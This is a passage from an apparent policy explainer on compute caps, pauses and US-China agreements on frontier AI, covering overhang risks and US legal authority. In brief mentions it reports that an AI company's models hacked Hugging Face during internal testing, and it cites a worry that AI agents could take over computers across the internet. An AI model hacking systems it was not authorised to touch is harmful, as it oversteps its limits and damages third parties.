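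The United States could lengthen its lead before slowing down. IFP estimates that American and allied equipment lets the United States produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But the United States has access to only ten times as much, because Chinese companies also buy approved American chips, smuggle restricted ones, obtain chips from foreign factories through intermediaries, and rent computing power abroad. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

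IFP thinks that, in the best case, the United States could extend its lead to more than two years by closing these gaps and preventing distillation. Every figure in the table would then triple. But the extra time would disappear if someone stole a leading model, and IFP says that AI companies can't yet prevent theft by a well-equipped state.

### How a joint limit changes the incentives

If two countries agree to a limit and each believes the other is complying, neither has to fear being overtaken. Either might still want to cheat, depending on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

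Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a joint limit at 60, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. These numbers are only illustrative. If building superintelligence first carries a probability r of catastrophe, then breaking the agreement is worth:

100 × (1 − r) − 1,000 × r

This is more than 60 only if r is below about 3.6%. A government that put the risk at 1% would be tempted to cheat, while one that put it at 10% would prefer to keep the agreement. Even the second government might race if it suspected its rival was already racing, because its own restraint would no longer prevent the catastrophe. Verification reduces that suspicion, and evidence of danger reduces the temptation to cheat.

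Such evidence has changed some minds in the industry. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of fast development, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after his company's models hacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

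Negotiators would care as much about the form of a joint limit as about its strictness. Under MIRI's cap, the United States and China could train models of the same size, so the United States would lose much of the benefit of having ten times as much computing power. Under a 15% cap on research compute, the United States would still have ten times as much for research as China. China therefore has reason to prefer the first kind of limit, and the United States the second.

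Export controls complicate the negotiations. IFP and Amodei want to tighten or keep them while seeking cooperation, since a longer lead gives the United States more time and something to bargain with. But Chinese leaders may not want to admit inspectors from a country that is cutting off their supply of chips. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and once it does, it would lose less by breaking an agreement.

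Beijing would then have to enforce the rules on local officials, who benefit when companies invest in their regions. During a campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors. A more hopeful precedent is that China has accepted international inspections of its civil nuclear industry.

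In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The United States and China also have an official dialogue on AI risks. Neither the hotline nor the dialogue limits compute. IFP suggests using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for automated AI research and to discuss which verification tools each side would accept. These steps would fall far short of a cap, but the two countries would need to settle both matters before they could agree on one.

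### What happens when a limit ends?

Critics of a pause warn of an "overhang". Developers may keep buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, then use everything they have accumulated at once when it ends. Capabilities may then jump faster than governments and safety researchers can handle.

The size of the jump depends on what the limit leaves free. If the stock of chips doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI found for newly sold chips, it would grow 6.3-fold in two years. If training methods improved threefold a year, they would become nine times as efficient. After a two-year ban on large training runs, the largest run could therefore grow by these amounts, measured by what it would have taken to get the same result with the old methods:

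| What continues during the ban | Possible jump |
|---|---|
| Chip purchases and research | 57-fold |
| Research only | 9-fold |
| Chip purchases only | 6.3-fold |
| Neither | None |

A 57-fold jump would be alarming, but in this example it would only bring developers to where they would have been without the ban. The world would have had two more years to prepare, but would then face two years of progress at once. Governments could avoid the jump by raising the cap gradually. Raising it 18% a month would match the pace before the ban, though developers with idle chips would press for faster increases.

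The jump would probably be smaller than 57-fold. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for large training runs, although growing customer demand might partly offset this. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that researchers would also make fewer useful discoveries without large test runs.

However, IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, two years of research and chip purchases would produce a jump of more than 600-fold. A long ban that leaves research free could therefore end very badly, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research too. A short ban carries much less risk of a jump but gives safety researchers less time.

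### From a ban to resilience

MIRI and the British campaign group ControlAI want to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, would forbid the most powerful models for 20 years. Nate Soares of MIRI compares AI to a bridge. He says that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it immediately. The comparison is persuasive if the risk is close to what Soares believes. But limits on AI could delay new treatments for patients who may have no alternative, whereas drivers can usually take another route when a bridge closes.

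The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for tools to slow automated AI research in case the world needed them. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they did not call for a slowdown at that time. The letter is therefore weak evidence of whether its signatories would support a compute cap.

The letter's signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed. Although these percentages are low, many of the companies' most senior researchers signed. Soares criticised the letter for playing down the danger, arguing that security measures and oversight would be useless once AI was rapidly improving itself.

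IFP supports preparation too, but would slow research only under certain conditions. Experts would first decide which kinds of automated AI research were likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to products for customers. AI might still improve much faster under this plan than it does now.

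This plan suits the mixed evidence on how quickly automation is speeding up AI. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models have started a faster trend, but IFP reports that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If automation has little effect, companies will never cross the thresholds and the public will lose almost nothing. But officials would have to notice a dangerous change and respond before it went too far. IFP itself describes a possible future in which large jumps in capability come weekly or even daily, and no ordinary regulator could keep up.

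Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions. They think AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions take time to adapt. In their view, AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so the speed at which developers improve their methods matters much less. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

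The Hugging Face incident is evidence against part of this view, because it happened during internal testing, before the public could use the models. Stronger computer security might have stopped the attack, which supports the case for resilience. But resilience is less effective against biological weapons. IFP notes that attackers would need less time and money than the people developing vaccines and detection systems.

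If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, a short limit would also cost less than its opponents fear, because businesses would still have years of work applying the models they already had.

The two leading American companies now support some kind of limit. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside companies, prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the overall pace. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the safety example Anthropic sets for other companies is still "woefully inadequate" and that the company is speeding up the race it wants to make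 safer.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who wrote it, also support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. To apply this capability limit, regulators would first need a way to measure the gap between people and machines.

### Could the US government order a limit now?

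Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make companies slow down with almost no preparation. Officials could probably write such an order quickly, but several lawyers doubt that the president has the power to issue one. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a strong system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing laws might achieve parts of it.

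One of those laws is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined whether the president could use it to force companies to submit models for review, and found no clear power to do so. They explain that one part of the Act lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders, another funds the production of critical goods, and a third lets officials collect information from companies. A ban on training would be even harder to justify, because the Act mainly helps the government get more of what it needs.

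President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their training runs, which is closer to collecting information than to limiting them. A Lawfare article describes the Act's powers to compel companies as a poor fit for AI, since Congress wrote them with steel mills and tank factories in mind. When the article appeared, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so any limit based on it would depend on further renewals.

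The Act may be more useful for a voluntary slowdown. Competitors that agree to restrict their output can break antitrust law, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Ball and Frazier say the Act lets the government arrange voluntary agreements that might otherwise be illegal. Ball later joined OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so his doubts about presidential power do not come from opposition to slowing down.

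Lawyers disagree more about the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. Bullock and colleagues considered it one of the more promising laws for overseeing AI, but Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject using it to impose reviews on American companies.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding that it had similar capabilities. These cases show that the government can keep a model from customers without a new law, but not that it can stop a company from training a model for its own use in the United States.

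The White House has been reluctant to claim broader powers. Its programme for examining new models in the 30 days before release is voluntary, and it has said overseeing all new models would harm free speech and innovation. Haug Partners, a law firm, suggests the president may be unable to make companies take part without new legislation. A compulsory cap on training would therefore probably have to come from Congress or the states. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and let states go further on most matters, which would allow California to pass a stricter limit such as SB 27.

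### Data centres and public opinion

IFP cites a recent Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area. Opponents blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars in the first three months of 2026. New York has stopped issuing permits for the largest new data centres, and 14 states are considering statewide moratoriums.

A moratorium on data centres is a crude limit on compute. It slows the growth in the number of chips whether companies would use them to train a dangerous model or to answer patients' questions, and developers can still use their existing chips for research. IFP fears that politicians will rush to adopt such bans if a serious accident happens before they have prepared something better.

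The Gallup result is weak evidence that people support a training cap, because it concerns data centres near their homes. Someone who dislikes the noise or expects higher electricity bills may not mind if a company trains a larger model in another state.
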